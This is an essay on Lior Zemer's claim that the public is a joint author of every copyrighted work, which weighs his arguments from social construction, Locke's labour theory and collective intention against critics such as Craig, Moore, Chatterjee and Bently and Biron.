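# Lior Zemer's social theory of authorship and what it implies for machine-made works

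## The public as co-author of every work

Lior Zemer argues that every copyrighted work has at least two authors, the individual who made it and the public, and that the public should therefore hold a property right in it. He is an intellectual property scholar and dean of the law school at Reichman University in Herzliya, Israel. According to his Reichman University faculty page, *Prof. Lior Zemer*, he earned his doctorate at York University in Toronto, worked for two judges at the European courts in Luxembourg and held posts at several English universities.

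Zemer first made the case in a long law review article, *The Copyright Moment* (2006). In the opening chapter of his book *The Idea of Authorship in Copyright* (2007), he calls each work a "joint enterprise of both the individual author and the public", and says he means this as a claim about entitlement and control as well as a point for academic debate.

### The law in brief

Copyright gives the author of a text, picture, piece of music or other work the exclusive right to copy, publish and adapt it for a limited time, now commonly the author's life plus 70 years. In the United States, the right arises as soon as the author fixes the work in tangible form, such as on paper or film. The author may then sell or license it. The US statute does not define "author", as the copyright scholar Jessica Litman points out in *Authorship Nonsense* (2026), and judges have supplied definitions. In 1989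 the Supreme Court described the author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression".

The work must also be original, which is a low bar. The author must not have copied it from someone else and must have added a modicum of creativity.

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, but not the idea itself. In 1930, for example, an American judge wrote that even if Shakespeare had held copyright in *Twelfth Night*, another writer could have put on stage a riotous knight who annoys a household. Ideas and facts are in the public domain, the stock of material that no one owns and anyone may use. Works enter it when their copyright expires.

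Two or more people can share a single copyright as joint authors. Under the US statute, they must prepare the work intending to merge their contributions into "inseparable or interdependent parts of a unitary whole". Bently and Biron explain in *Discontinuities between legal conceptions of authorship and social practices* (2014) that British law requires joint authors to collaborate under some common plan, and each must make a significant and original contribution to the expression. Someone who supplies only ideas does not qualify.

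### From the Romantic author to public ownership

Scholars had been attacking the Romantic idea of the author, as an individual who creates alone from his or her own genius, for about two decades before Zemer wrote. Bracha (2008), in *The Ideology of Authorship Revisited*, describes a group of them as treating the author as "an ideological construct". Martha Woodmansee traced the idea's history and found it recent. Renaissance readers thought of an author as a craftsman, sometimes inspired by the muses or by God. With the lawyer Peter Jaszi, she argued that most modern writing in business, government and the sciences is collaborative, though teachers still present writing as solitary. James Boyle argued that the Romantic idea skews the law, and summed up the result as "Authors tend to win." Rosemary Coombe objected to private ownership of shared symbols, such as a celebrity's public image,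 which audiences help to make.

Zemer accepts nearly all of this criticism of the Romantic author but complains that it stops short. Boyle does not oppose authors' rights as such. Woodmansee and Jaszi replace the single author with several collaborating individuals but leave out the wider community. Zemer wants the rejection of the Romantic author to change who owns the work. He thinks the others miss what he calls the authorial collectivity, meaning the public's part in making every copyrighted work.

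Others had drawn conclusions about ownership before Zemer. By Zemer's own account, Carys Craig argued in 2002 that works produced by collective labour ought to have collective owners. The closest forerunner is Steven Wilf, whose article *Who Authors Trademarks?* (1999) Zemer credits with advocating joint ownership between authors and the public. "We have met the author," Wilf wrote, "and it is us." On this view, consumers help to make a trademark by giving it meaning in the marketplace.

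I think most readers would say on reflection that trademarks are the easier case and an awkward model for copyright. Buyers attach meaning to a particular mark after a company has launched it, and a mark that nobody recognises is nearly worthless. A poem, however, can be finished and under copyright before anyone else reads it. The public gave the poet a language and a tradition of verse, but it did so before the poem was written and gave the same things to every other poet. The nearest parallel to buyers giving a mark meaning is the public interpreting a work, but Zemer says that this role should not be the basis for new limits on copyright. His argument therefore has to rest on what the public supplies before the work exists.

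### How the argument runs

*The Copyright Moment* starts from the claim that authors and original works are social constructs. Zemer takes the meaning of "social construct" from the philosopher Ian Hacking, who noticed that people apply the term to something that looks inevitable and then claim that it need not have existed, or need not be as it is. Many add that it is bad as it stands, and that we would be much better off if we abolished or radically changed it. Hacking stresses that a person can accept that something is not inevitable without accepting these further claims.

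Copyright itself fails the opening condition because nobody thinks it inevitable. Everyone knows that legislatures and courts made it. Zemer therefore applies the formula to two narrower categories that people do take for granted, the author as a kind of person and "original work" as a class of objects. These are also what Hacking calls interactive kinds. Unlike quarks, which are unaffected by their label, people who learn that they are "authors" may begin to behave as authors are supposed to, and their behaviour in turn changes what the label means. According to Zemer, courts and writers have reinforced each other's belief in solitary creation in this way.

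Zemer then goes further than Hacking, who rejects the view that everything is a social construct. Zemer says that almost everything in copyright is socially constructed "all the way down". He anticipates the objection that this is too obvious to be worth saying, and answers that people agree copyright is a human invention but still treat sole authorship as natural, so their agreement has no effect on the law.

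Even if that is right, it is not enough for Zemer's argument. Hacking's formula shows that the category of author has a history and could change, but Hacking separates the category from the things that fall under it. The construct is "not, in the first instance, the individual people". The category "original work" could be entirely contingent, and Picasso could still have painted every inch of *Guernica*. A public property right would also be a social construct. To show that the public has a share in particular works, Zemer needs a claim about how people make them, and he looks for one in psychology.

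In *The Art of Thought*, Graham Wallas divided creative work into four stages. In preparation, the creator works consciously on a problem for a long time and then puts it aside. During incubation, the ideas recombine unconsciously. Illumination brings a glimmer of the answer, and verification often brings the answer itself. Zemer sees each stage as building on the one before, starting with material from outside the creator. He argues that thought relies on shared symbols and past experience, so an inborn capacity becomes a talent only through contact with a culture. In his view, the individual also contributes personality, judgment and some innate endowment, and neither the individual nor the culture is enough alone.

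This is plausible as psychology, but the public contributes almost entirely to preparation. The other three stages, as Wallas describes them, could all take place in one person's head. The four stages show that the artist depends on a culture, which is a weaker relation than collaborating with it.

The last step is to redefine the copyright moment, the point at which a work comes into being. Under current law, Zemer says, this is when one or more individuals take ideas from the public domain and express them in a tangible medium, and from then on they own the whole. The economists William Landes and Richard Posner had similarly described a work as the joint output of two inputs, only one of which copyright protects. Zemer instead defines the moment as the joining of commonly owned material with the individual's contribution in "an inseparable unitary whole". This wording closely follows the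 US definition of a joint work, but that definition also requires an intention to merge the contributions, which the public seems to lack. Zemer addresses this difficulty elsewhere.

He adds that the moment "starts when the individual interacts in society with the intention to create", which makes it sound more like a process lasting months or years. The exact timing matters less to his argument than the claim that an author never becomes the first owner of something wholly new. Theories of original appropriation, which explain how a person can come to own something that had no owner, therefore do not apply to copyright. Following the philosopher James Grunebaum, Zemer suspects that "unowned" in such theories just means "not privately owned", which leaves out the possibility that the thing already belonged to everyone.

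### Picasso, Matisse and a third party

Zemer's lead example is an exhibition that paired works by Pablo Picasso and Henri Matisse. To persuade collectors to lend their pictures for a year, the curators laid out cards with reproductions, matching a Picasso nude with a Matisse nude and an acrobat with acrobats. The pairings showed how closely each artist had watched the other. Zemer says both artists gained from the relationship and copyright rewards both. He wants to count the public as a third party to their project, one that copyright does not reward.

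Later in the article, Zemer discusses Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* in detail and also applies his argument to Shakespeare, Mozart, Dada collage and the Zapruder film of the Kennedy assassination. Picasso's picture, painted in 1907, shows five prostitutes in a Barcelona brothel, and art historians treat it as a radical break. Zemer draws on the psychologist Robert Weisberg to trace its parts. The oval faces and lozenge-shaped eyes come from ancient Iberian reliefs that Picasso saw at the Louvre in 1906, and the large scrolled ears from two antique statues he acquired in 1907. He took the flat noses from Matisse's *Portrait of Marguerite*, which he obtained the same year. The two seated women on the right draw on Cézanne, and the two in the centre on Manet's *Olympia* and Goya's *Naked Maja*. Picasso reworked the canvas extensively after visiting an ethnographic museum, and the distortions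 date from then. Weisberg also lists one change with no outside source, the removal of two male figures, which Picasso based on his own judgment of the picture.

This is very strong evidence against the Romantic author but oddly weak evidence for the public as co-author, because nearly every debt on the list is to particular people, such as Matisse, Cézanne, Goya, or sculptors whose names are lost. These debts are examples of the collaboration between individuals for which Zemer faults Woodmansee and Jaszi. He deals with the problem by defining "the public" to include both the general public and other individual contributors who neither take part in creating the particular work nor show any intention to share the property in it. Under this definition, Matisse would seem to belong to the public in the case of the *Demoiselles*.

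The definition has a drawback in cases like Coombe's Picasso example. Coombe had pointed out that when a statue that a community made for its own purposes appears in a Picasso painting, the law treats reproductions of it there as the embodiment of Picasso's personality. If anyone has a grievance here, it is that community, and a right held by the public at large would not obviously help it.

### What the public would gain

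Zemer devotes the seventh chapter of the book, "Doctrinal payoffs: the public as a joint author", to the legal consequences. The article outlines the public's entitlement. Because the public contributes to works, it should have "reasonable access" to them and be able "to enjoy and exploit its contribution". Authors keep property rights and their reward, but lose the exclusive claim to the whole work.

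The largest change concerns access. Litman, in an earlier article that Zemer discusses at length, defended the public domain as the store of raw material that authors need. Zemer thinks this is too little, and that a public that helped make a novel or film should have some right to the finished work while it is still under copyright. The status of permitted uses would also change. The American fair use doctrine lets people use parts of a protected work without permission in certain circumstances, but Zemer objects that it is narrow and treats the public as secondary. If the public were a co-owner, a teacher who copied a chapter for a class could presumably claim to be using something partly her own. Zemer also complains that protection can last more than a century, but he proposes no new term in his article.

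The ordinary rules of joint authorship do not work well when the public is one of the authors. Copyright in a joint work runs for a fixed period after the last author dies. The public does not die, so on a literal reading the copyright would never end, which is the opposite of what Zemer wants. In Britain, no joint author may exploit the work without the consent of the others, so a novelist would need the public's permission to publish. American courts have traditionally let each joint author exploit the work and account to the others for the proceeds, so any publisher could print a new novel in the public's name as long as the novelist got a share.

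In her 2008 review, *In search of copyright author(s)*, Charlotte Waelde called Zemer's book an "excellent addition" to the critical literature and said that his argument for joint ownership takes readers further than they may have been before. She also called joint ownership "a tough challenge" because of the legal incidents that come with it, and described his attempt to meet it as "noble". A reviewer in the *Journal of Intellectual Property Rights* predicted that the book would draw both admiration and criticism. Sharon Wang reviewed it for Canadian law librarians in 2008, and Quan Zhou for a communications law journal in 2009.

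### From contributing to owning

Zemer's critics can accept that the public contributed to every work and still deny that the public should own a share. Most of the dispute is about whether supplying a language and a set of styles counts as authoring.

Current law plainly does not treat the public as a co-author of every work. When the estate of Bob Marley objected to a 2017 song by the rock band The Killers, the band agreed to list Marley, who died in 1981, as a co-author. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, points out that under US copyright law an author must intentionally contribute protected expression to the work, and that influencing it is not enough. Zemer's public is even further from the work than Marley was, because he defines its members as people who took no part in creating that particular work.

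Zemer would reply, fairly, that the law's definition is what is in dispute. His better argument is that copyright differs from other property because the public shapes the means of expression. An English novel is made of the English language, whereas a chair contains nothing of the carpenter's teacher. This shows that the public's contribution is part of the product, but not that it is part of what copyright protects, since no novelist acquires any right over English. The novelist's claim is to the selection and arrangement, where the public's contribution is much harder to find.

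Bently and Biron raise a further worry about a different proposal, by Rochelle Dreyfuss, which would count contributors of ideas and funding as authors. They note that it might admit "the public at large" as authors too, and ask why anyone should inflate authorship to that extent. If ideas count as authorial contributions, copyright may spread to cover them, and later writers could have less material free to use. Zemer does not intend this, since he wants to weaken exclusive rights. But he describes the common stock of culture as the public's property, and an owner can in principle set conditions on how its property is used.

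Another question is whether copyright already compensates the public for its contribution. Authors use existing ideas and styles for free, and in return the public may use the new work's ideas at once, parts of its expression under fair use, and all of it when the term ends. Zemer thinks the public gets too little because fair use is too narrow, the line between idea and expression is blurred enough to let authors control ideas, and the term is too long. These are serious complaints about how much the public receives, but a legislature could meet them all with a shorter term and broader exceptions, without recognizing co-authorship.

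Such reforms would leave out Zemer's remaining point, that the law gives the public an interest where it ought to give it a right. Legislators can weigh an interest against others and trade it away, and over the twentieth century they repeatedly lengthened copyright. A right would be harder to weaken. I find this the most persuasive reason for his position, though it supports entrenching the public's claims and could hold without any theory of who wrote what.

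Someone would also have to exercise the right. Bently and Biron mention a scientific article in *Nature* with 151 named authors. If all of them were joint authors under British law, 150 could agree to publish and the last could still refuse. Treating the public as a single contributor avoids the need for every member's consent, but somebody must then speak for the public. Boyle had called for a coalition to protect the public domain, and Zemer answers in the article that "The coalition is us," but he names no body to act for it. A government agency could hold the right, but this would make the state part-owner of every novel, including those that attack it. Alternatively, each member of the public could exercise the right directly. It would then amount to a general permission to use works within reasonable limits, much like a generous version of fair use.

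Litman finds that American judges strongly prefer works with one author, although the statute provides for several and many kinds of work, including theatre and film, routinely have them. The statutory test is whether the collaborators intended to merge their contributions, and they need not have agreed on how to divide the credit or the money. Judges have nonetheless developed rules that "minimize, reallocate, or erase" the work of inconvenient collaborators, and Litman calls these rules nonsense. Her findings support Zemer's diagnosis, since the single author still dominates the case law twenty years after his article. They also suggest that his remedy would meet resistance. If judges disregard people who wrote part of a work, they are unlikely to recognize the public as a co-author. Nobody would have to prove the public's share case by case, because Zemer gives it a share in every work,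 but a share that exists whatever anyone did works like a general limit on copyright.

Roberta Kwall reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in her review, *The author as Steward 'for limited times'*. She criticises Zemer's thesis and its practical implications, then suggests another way to serve his concern for the public domain. The person we ordinarily call the author would be a steward of the work, with duties to the public as well as ownership rights, because those rights exist to serve a larger social need. On this model, nobody has to hold the public's share or consent on its behalf. The duties fall on a known person, and a court could enforce them if the law said who may sue. Zemer would probably think this concedes too much, since a steward's duties need not rest on anything the public did. He wants the public to be owed its share as a labourer is owed for work, and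 he uses John Locke to argue for this.

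## Locke's labour theory turned towards the public

John Locke (1632–1704) set out his theory of property in the fifth chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government*. He believed God gave the earth to all people in common. But as *Intellectual Property, Independent Creation, and the Lockean Commons* (Chatterjee, 2022) explains, nobody can eat a common apple without keeping it from everyone else, so people need some way of turning common things into private ones. Locke ruled out asking for everyone's consent, because anyone who waited for it would starve despite the abundance of food.

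Locke's solution starts from self-ownership. "Every Man has a Property in his own Person," he wrote, and so each person also owns the labour of his body and the work of his hands. Someone who picks an apple from a wild tree mixes that labour with it. Because nobody else has a right to the labour, nobody else has a right to the apple. The copyright scholar Wendy Gordon restates the argument in terms of harm: anyone who takes the apple also takes the picker's labour, and people have a duty not to harm one another.

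Locke set limits on what a labourer may take. The labourer must leave "enough, and as good" for others, a condition philosophers call the Lockean proviso. He may not take more than he can use before it spoils, and if he lets apples rot, he has invaded his neighbour's share. In the *First Treatise* Locke added a principle of charity, which gives people in extreme need a right to the surplus of others.

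Most writers who apply Locke's theory to copyright conclude that authors should have strong rights. A poem seems to be almost entirely its author's labour, and Locke's limits on property hardly seem to matter, since ideas do not rot and any number of people can use the same one at once. Justin Hughes, who wrote a landmark article on the subject in 1988, thought intellectual property might be the only kind that really leaves enough and as good for others. Eighteenth-century advocates of copyright as an author's natural right also built their case on Locke's theory, according to Primary Sources on Copyright's *Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)*. In 1984 the US Supreme Court cited Locke when it treated trade secrets as property.

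In a 1993 article, Gordon accepted copyright as a natural right but used Locke's proviso to restrict it. In *A Natural Right to Copy*, Lunney (2019) credits her with showing that a natural right need not be unduly broad or last forever.

### Two flaws in the usual reading

In *The Making of a New Copyright Lockean* (2006), Zemer builds on Gordon but accuses her and nearly everyone else in the field of reading too little Locke. They rely only on the chapter about property and so say that he never discussed intellectual property, which Zemer calls a fatal flaw. The other flaw he finds is the assumption that Locke's theory can only serve exclusive private rights.

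Zemer's main target here is Craig's (2002) *Locke, Labour, and Limiting the Author’s Right*. Craig objects that a labour theory bases copyright on the bond between an author and a work, and so puts the rights-holder's interests ahead of the public's. She thinks the theory risks "copyright expansionism" and that the law should replace it with an approach based on the public interest. Zemer calls this only "partially incorrect". He grants that Locke is hard to reimagine within the *Second Treatise*, which is mainly concerned with the individual, but replies that Locke's other writings supply what is missing.

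That is a large concession, because the *Second Treatise* is the text that courts cite. It also means Zemer's case depends heavily on the other writings.

### Locke on books and study

The most useful of them is *Liberty of the Press*, a set of papers Locke wrote in 1694 and 1695 against renewing the Licensing Act of 1662. Under the Act, a licenser had to approve every book before publication, and the Stationers' Company, the guild of London printers and booksellers, held perpetual rights in the titles on its register. Locke had suffered from this himself, since the Company had turned down his Latin and English edition of Aesop. *When the Law Advances Access to Learning* (Willinsky, 2017) describes his further complaint that the Company seized an imported edition of Cicero, better than any printed in England, and kept it for a good while before it went on sale at six shillings and eightpence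 a copy.

Locke sent his criticisms to Edward Clarke, a friend in Parliament. He thought it absurd that anyone should own the writings of ancient authors. He suggested limiting booksellers' property in works they bought from living authors to 50 or 70 years after the author's death or the first printing. When Clarke helped draft a replacement bill, Locke proposed a clause giving authors the sole right to reprint their books for a number of years that he left blank. He also wanted copies of new books to go to the university libraries. The bill failed, but the old Act lapsed in 1695. Willinsky traces Locke's proposals into the Statute of Anne of 1710, the first modern copyright law.

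These papers settle one point in Zemer's favour, that Locke did write about authors' rights, but the kind of right he had in mind is less clear. *As Newton Meets the A-Bomb, So Locke Meets Copyright*, an essay on Law & Liberty, argues that copyright is a privilege created by the state and that Locke's theory of property should be kept for tangible things. Another essay on the same site argues the opposite, that Locke expressly recognised copyright as property. Both sides can cite Locke, who wanted the bill to secure "the author's property in his copy" but gave the author a "privilege" in his draft clause. Chatterjee adds that Locke did not connect authors' rights to his own theory of property in the memorandum.

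Locke's time limit is also odd evidence for weaker copyright. Zemer praises Locke for predicting the modern international standard and, on the next page, for offering an alternative to the present term. But seventy years after the author's death is already the term in the United States. Only the version of Locke's limit that runs from first printing would shorten it much.

More importantly, the public appears in these papers as people who buy and read books. Locke wanted them to have good editions at fair prices, and never suggested that they had helped write anything. This gives the public an interest in copyright, but not the right that Zemer wants for it.

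Zemer turns next to *Labour*, a short note of 1693. Locke thought people should spend twelve hours a day usefully occupied, and he first proposed six hours of study for the scholar. In case this did not preserve the distinction of ranks, he offered another division, in which the gentleman or scholar would spend nine hours on thought and reading and three on "some honest labour", and the manual worker would spend nine hours at work and three on knowledge. Zemer infers that Locke counted study as labour and therefore had intellectual products in mind when he wrote about property.

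The wording of the second division is evidence against this, because there Locke contrasts the scholar's reading with honest labour. Even if reading were labour, the inference would still be weak, because Locke's note is about how to share out work so that people have more health, knowledge and plenty. A person can labour for nine hours without coming to own anything new, and a scholar who reads Cicero all day does not come to own any of his writing.

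Zemer draws evidence from Locke's theory of property itself, in section 44 of the *Second Treatise*. Locke says there that once "Invention and Arts had improved the conveniences of Life", most of what a man used for his support or comfort was "perfectly his own". Zemer takes "invention and arts" to include intellectual works. He then says that Locke mistakenly failed to distinguish cultural property from physical property, and so let a single creator own all of it exclusively. In Zemer's view, Locke corrected the error a few years later in *Liberty of the Press*.

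On a simpler reading, Locke made no mistake. The things a man owns in this sentence are the goods he lives on, such as bread and cloth, and invention explains why they have become better. Zemer's reading also weakens his own case considerably. If section 44 does cover books, then in the one place where Locke brings them into his theory of property, he gives them wholly to the individual, which is exactly what Craig feared.

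### Where authors get their ideas

Zemer finds better support in the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke's account of the origins of knowledge. Locke compared the mind at birth to "white Paper". Experience supplies it with simple ideas, such as yellow, cold and sweet, which it cannot refuse. The mind then actively combines these into complex ideas. A musician can put together a tune in silence, and whoever invented printing had an idea of it before it existed. But people cannot make simple ideas themselves. They can only join and divide the ones they already have, just as a craftsman can reshape matter but cannot add an atom to it.

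Zemer argues that the active part of this process justifies the author's right, because an author who forms a new combination adds to what people already knew. The passive part rules out the Romantic author, whose ideas would have to come from nowhere. It also fits Zemer's claim that authors are social constructs, and he concludes that their works are "collectively produced entities".

The conclusion goes further than Locke did. Locke named two sources of ideas, the objects people perceive and the operations of their own minds. He did not count other people as a source. A castaway could learn what yellow is from a lemon and what cold is from the sea. Other people contribute through language, which Locke called "the common Tye of Society". He thought that people most often acquire complex ideas when someone explains a word for something they have never seen. This passage helps Zemer most,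 and it shows that authors depend on other speakers. But readers have also drawn a different view of authorship from the *Essay*. Enderle (2016) argues that the jurist William Blackstone and the poet Edward Young used Locke's theories of ideas to describe writing as "uncommunicative expression", which is far from Zemer's picture of authorship as social exchange.

### Can the public labour?

Put in order, Zemer's argument runs as follows.

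1. Locke's theory of property covers intangible works, and mental effort counts as labour.
2. Labour is what entitles people to property.
3. Nobody creates from nothing, so every author combines materials that already exist.
4. Authors get these materials through experience, language and contact with others.
5. In supplying them, the public labours on the work.
6. The public is therefore a Lockean labourer, just as the author is, and owns a share of every copyrighted work.

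There is little historical evidence for the first premise, but Zemer could do without it. Chatterjee thinks Locke probably did not intend his theory to cover intellectual property but applies it anyway, arguing that a theory can fit cases its inventor never considered. The third premise is sound and the fourth is largely true, so most of the difficulty is in the fifth.

Zemer reasons that if only labour creates a title, the public's contribution "must satisfy the requirement of labor", and he counts "general social and cultural input" as meeting it. This comes close to assuming what he has to prove. He adds in a footnote that there is no need to question the public's exact contribution, because no work would exist without it. He also says that the public meets the strict test for joint authorship proposed by the American copyright scholar Paul Goldstein, under which each contribution must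 be copyrightable by itself. But the words, ideas and styles that the public supplies fail that test. And people do not own part of a work just because it would not exist without them, as a novelist's parents do not own part of the novel.

An indefinite public also fits badly into Locke's argument. Locke holds that people own their labour because they own themselves, and he speaks of bodies and hands, which the public does not have. Perhaps the labour of its members adds up to the public's, but then any title would belong to the particular people who coined the words or invented the sonnet, most of whom are dead. For the public to own labour as a single entity, it would have to own itself as one, and Locke has no such idea. Zemer admits that Locke "did not account for the role of collective labor" and calls this perhaps one of the greatest difficulties in applying the chapter to intellectual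 property.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether a man who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has wasted his juice. Zemer uses a similar example, with white paint and a river, to show why Locke needed the proviso. The example is also a problem for Zemer, because what people contribute to a language spreads as thinly as the juice, into every book anyone writes in it. It is hard to see why that contribution should give them a claim to any of those books.

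Zemer's point about value is stronger. He cites Horacio Spector, who argued that labour explains only the value a person adds to a thing, and so cannot justify owning all of it. Edwin Hettinger had also called intellectual products "fundamentally social products", because every thinker relies on earlier ones. If they are right, authors own more than their labour justifies. But this does not show that the public earned the rest by working, since the rest may have been common all along.

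Seana Shiffrin argues, as Chatterjee reports, that Locke allowed private ownership only because people could not otherwise make use of common things. An apple feeds one person, but everyone can read the same poem, so there is no need to take the poem out of common use. Peterson (2008) replies that Shiffrin neglects Locke's view that makers have a right to what they have made. If Shiffrin is right, the public gets more than a joint share and does not have to be an author to get it. For someone with Zemer's aims, her argument looks like a better use of Locke than the labour argument.

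### What the limits do for the public

The limits on property protect everyone, whether or not they contributed. Zemer treats them as conditions that a labourer must meet before he gains a full right. Until then, he has only the same liberty as everyone else to use the common. The principle of charity works a little differently. Zemer agrees with Gordon that it restricts an author's right whenever the public, or a particular user, is in need.

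Hughes thought that the rule against spoilage did not really apply to intellectual property, because ideas keep their value. Zemer accepts that ideas do not perish. He also rejects Craig's suggestion that an owner can waste an idea by keeping it quiet, since a free society cannot force people to talk. But he says that published works do lose value, because novels become dated and computer programs become obsolete, often long before their copyright expires. By the time the public can use them freely, they have lost most of their value. This argument stretches Locke's rule somewhat, as a novel that sells well is not going to waste. The rule fits out-of-print books much better, and Locke complained that dormant rights caused many good books "to be lost".

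Zemer illustrates Locke's "enough and as good" condition with a field of wild strawberries. Someone who picks every berry does no lasting wrong, because more will grow next season, but someone who uproots the bushes does. He compares exclusive copyright to uprooting a bush because it can stop people from making new works out of an existing one, and he doesn't think leaving them the bare idea is enough.

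The comparison doesn't say who planted the bush. Moore (2012), in *A Lockean Theory of Intellectual Property Revisited*, would say that the author did. Moore calls Locke's view "deeply individualistic" and lists Zemer among the scholars who deny this. In his version, creating a work gives its maker a weak claim against interference, which becomes a property right if it leaves nobody worse off than they were immediately before. Nobody could read a novel before someone wrote it, so a novelist who keeps it from others takes nothing they had. Moore argues that people who demand that she also make them better off are demanding free rides.

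Zemer could answer that people who helped to make the novel do lose something when its author shuts them out, but this relies again on the premise that the public laboured. He has another answer that does not need that premise. Following the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, he points out that Mickey Mouse has become part of everyone's life, whether they wanted him there or not. Gordon similarly argues that a creator who has changed people's situation cannot then refuse them the tools they need to cope with it. Moore examines the moment just before the creator takes control, so his test can easily miss a harm that develops over decades of exposure. This seems a real gap in his account, though it affects famous works far more than obscure ones.

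In *Lockean Copyright versus Lockean Property* (2020), Chatterjee agrees with most philosophers that Locke's theory fails for ordinary property, but argues that a Lockean theory of copyright escapes the most compelling objections. Copyright, Chatterjee explains, takes less from others than ownership of land or apples does. The owner of a field can fence everyone else out, whereas copyright covers only expression and allows a second author to publish the same thing if she arrived at it independently, so it removes nothing from the common stock. Patents do remove something, because they bind even independent inventors.

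The resulting rights are modest. Chatterjee's *The Fruits of Authorship* (2022) would make many aspects of copyright narrower and weaker than they are now, so that the law recognises all authors equally. Zemer wants much the same reduction in authors' control, but Chatterjee bases it on the rights of other authors and gives the public no share as a maker. To defend that share, Zemer needs something the public does together, and he looks for it in the intentions that a group can hold as a group.

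## Intention and dialogue as conditions of authorship

People often contribute to something without meaning to, like the neighbours whose quarrel ends up in a novel. In *"We-Intention" and the Limits of Copyright* (2006), Zemer accepts that authorship requires intention, so he has to show that the public has it too. He asks only whether the public can intend to take part in authorship, a question he thinks comes before any discussion of ownership. He leaves aside how much the public contributes and what share it should get.

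### What an author must intend

Zemer takes his tests from two writers. The philosopher Lawrence Becker set three conditions that must all hold for a thing to have an author. Its history must lead back to the intentions of some agent or agents. Those agents must form a mental representation of the thing and carry it out. And the representation must either make up the thing itself or play a substantial causal role in producing it. Under these conditions, someone who accidentally leaves a footprint in wet cement has made it but is not its author.

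Elisha Qimron deciphered one of the Dead Sea Scrolls from fragments, making many educated guesses, and an Israeli court recognised his copyright in the result. In response, the copyright lawyer David Nimmer distinguished the intent to create a work from the intent to create a work of authorship. He argued that only the second should earn copyright, and that a claimant should have to show that he meant "to imbue subjectivity into the mix". Ray Patterson, another copyright scholar, thought Qimron plainly failed this test because he wanted to convey what the ancient writer had written, and any creativity of his own would have damaged both that purpose and his reputation.

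Jane Ginsburg would not make intent a general condition of authorship, but she accepts it for joint works, where it can help sort out rival claims. The public's claim is of this kind, so Zemer needs to prove intent even on her view. If his argument succeeds, it shows only that the public can intend to author. The US statute requires joint authors to intend to merge their contributions. That is a different requirement, as Zemer says in a footnote, and he leaves it to a separate article.

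Nimmer's test is a surprising choice for Zemer. If Qimron fails it because he was not trying to put anything of himself into the text, then people who keep a language alive by speaking it seem to fail it even more clearly. Zemer answers this problem by arguing that a group can intend things that its members do not individually have in mind.

### Three accounts of intending together

On the simplest account, which philosophers call summative, a group has an attitude when all or most of its members have it. John Searle argued that this leaves something out. He compared people who all run to the same building when it starts to rain with actors who make the same run because a film director tells them to. The movements could be identical, but each person in the first group thinks "I intend to get out of the rain", while the actors are doing something together. Each actor has a we-intention, a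 thought of the form "we intend", and derives his own part from it.

Searle puts the we-intention inside each person's head. He says society consists only of individuals, so there is no group mind, and even a brain in a vat could have a we-intention. Someone could therefore have one and be wrong about whether anyone else shared it. Michael Bratman also places intentions in individual minds, but on his account they interlock. When two people intend to paint together, their interlocking attitudes help them coordinate what they do and give them a framework for bargaining when they disagree.

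Zemer says that on Searle's account, the public could form a we-intention only if its members had that intention in their heads, and few people think "we intend to write novels". He therefore turns to Margaret Gilbert, who explains group intention by what people have committed themselves to. In her best-known example, two people are out for a walk together. Each owes it to the other to keep walking together, and if one strides off ahead, the other may fairly complain.

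Gilbert calls people with a joint commitment of this kind a plural subject. They create the commitment by expressing to each other their willingness to be committed. They must do so under common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows about these expressions and knows that the others know. She sees no reason in principle why a large population could not do the same. For example, the inhabitants of an island could express their willingness to "people living on this island" without having met most of them.

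### Does the public intend to author?

With these materials, Zemer builds an argument that has five premises.

1. Nobody is an author without intending to be one.
2. A group can have intentions that are more than the sum of its members' intentions.
3. The public is jointly committed to preserving its culture.
4. That commitment includes an intention to take part in making works of authorship.
5. The public has no consciousness, but a group can intend without it.

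Zemer concludes that the public is a plural subject that intends to author, and so deserves a right in every copyrighted work. He says he means this literally.

Few people would dispute the premise that groups can have intentions. Deborah Tollefsen, a philosopher whom Zemer relies on heavily, points out that people regularly hold groups morally and legally responsible, and that this makes sense only if groups can intend what they do. For example, a court that fines a company for fraud holds the company itself literally responsible.

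To show that the public is committed to its culture, Zemer starts from other shared commitments, such as protecting water supplies and limiting nuclear weapons. He then points out that copyright leaves ideas free, trademark offices refuse to register offensive words, and states have signed a series of treaties on intellectual property. He takes these as signs of a public will to keep culture from becoming wholly private. But the same laws give copyright to the author alone. If they reflect what the public intends, then the public intends authors to own their works, and Zemer himself says that the public accepts copyright as its means of regulating ownership. He could reply that the law reflects the public's will badly, but then he needs other evidence of what the public wants.

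Gilbert's islanders also have to express their readiness to one another, and the public has done nothing similar. Zemer substitutes a tacit agreement that people share "by virtue of our humanity". This is partly plausible, since two people can start walking together before either has said a word. Zemer also cites Anthonie Meijers, who holds that many social activities rest on implicit agreements, though Zemer concedes that Meijers was writing about fairly small groups. The larger difficulty is that nobody can decline a commitment that comes with being human, whereas silence between walkers counts as agreement because either of them could have turned back. Zemer allows for dissenters and says they do not affect the public's intention, but this makes it hard to say what would count as evidence that the public has no such intention.

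The step from preserving culture to making works is the weakest in this argument. Gilbert holds that two parties collectively intend to do X if and only if they are jointly committed to intend to do X. Zemer applies this plausibly to preserving the public domain and the cultural environment. But his conclusion requires a joint commitment to intend to take part in creating works, and ultimately in creating each particular novel or song. A town that votes to fund its library doesn't thereby intend to help write the books. Zemer answers that the public keeps supplying authors with materials, and that this reveals an "implicit, yet undisputable" intention to participate. Like the labour argument, this shows that the public contributes, but it leaves open whether anyone intended to do so.

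The British requirement of collaboration would be a further obstacle. Bently and Biron explain that someone who independently adds to or improves a work does not meet this requirement. A novelist can coordinate with a co-writer, but the public usually learns of the novel when it reaches the shops.

The remaining issue is consciousness. Tollefsen argues that groups are not individual subjects, so it is a mistake to require them to have the features of individual subjects. But Becker's test requires a mental representation. To meet it, Zemer turns to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who compared society to a brain. Just as a person's thoughts arise from brain cells without being present in any one of them, collective representations arise from the association of minds and go beyond what any individual thinks. Zemer concludes that the public can have representations even though it has no mind.

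Tollefsen's argument does not fit the public well. She bases a group's rationality on an organisational structure that gives its members a common point of view from which to deliberate. A company has a board and a way of reaching decisions, but the public has neither. Durkheim is not much more help, because Becker's conditions concern a representation of the thing to be made. A society may well have a collective idea of what a sonnet is, but not of a particular sonnet that someone has yet to write. Zemer can count the public as an author only by loosening the test he began by accepting, and that would make it hard for him to insist on consciousness in any other non-human author.

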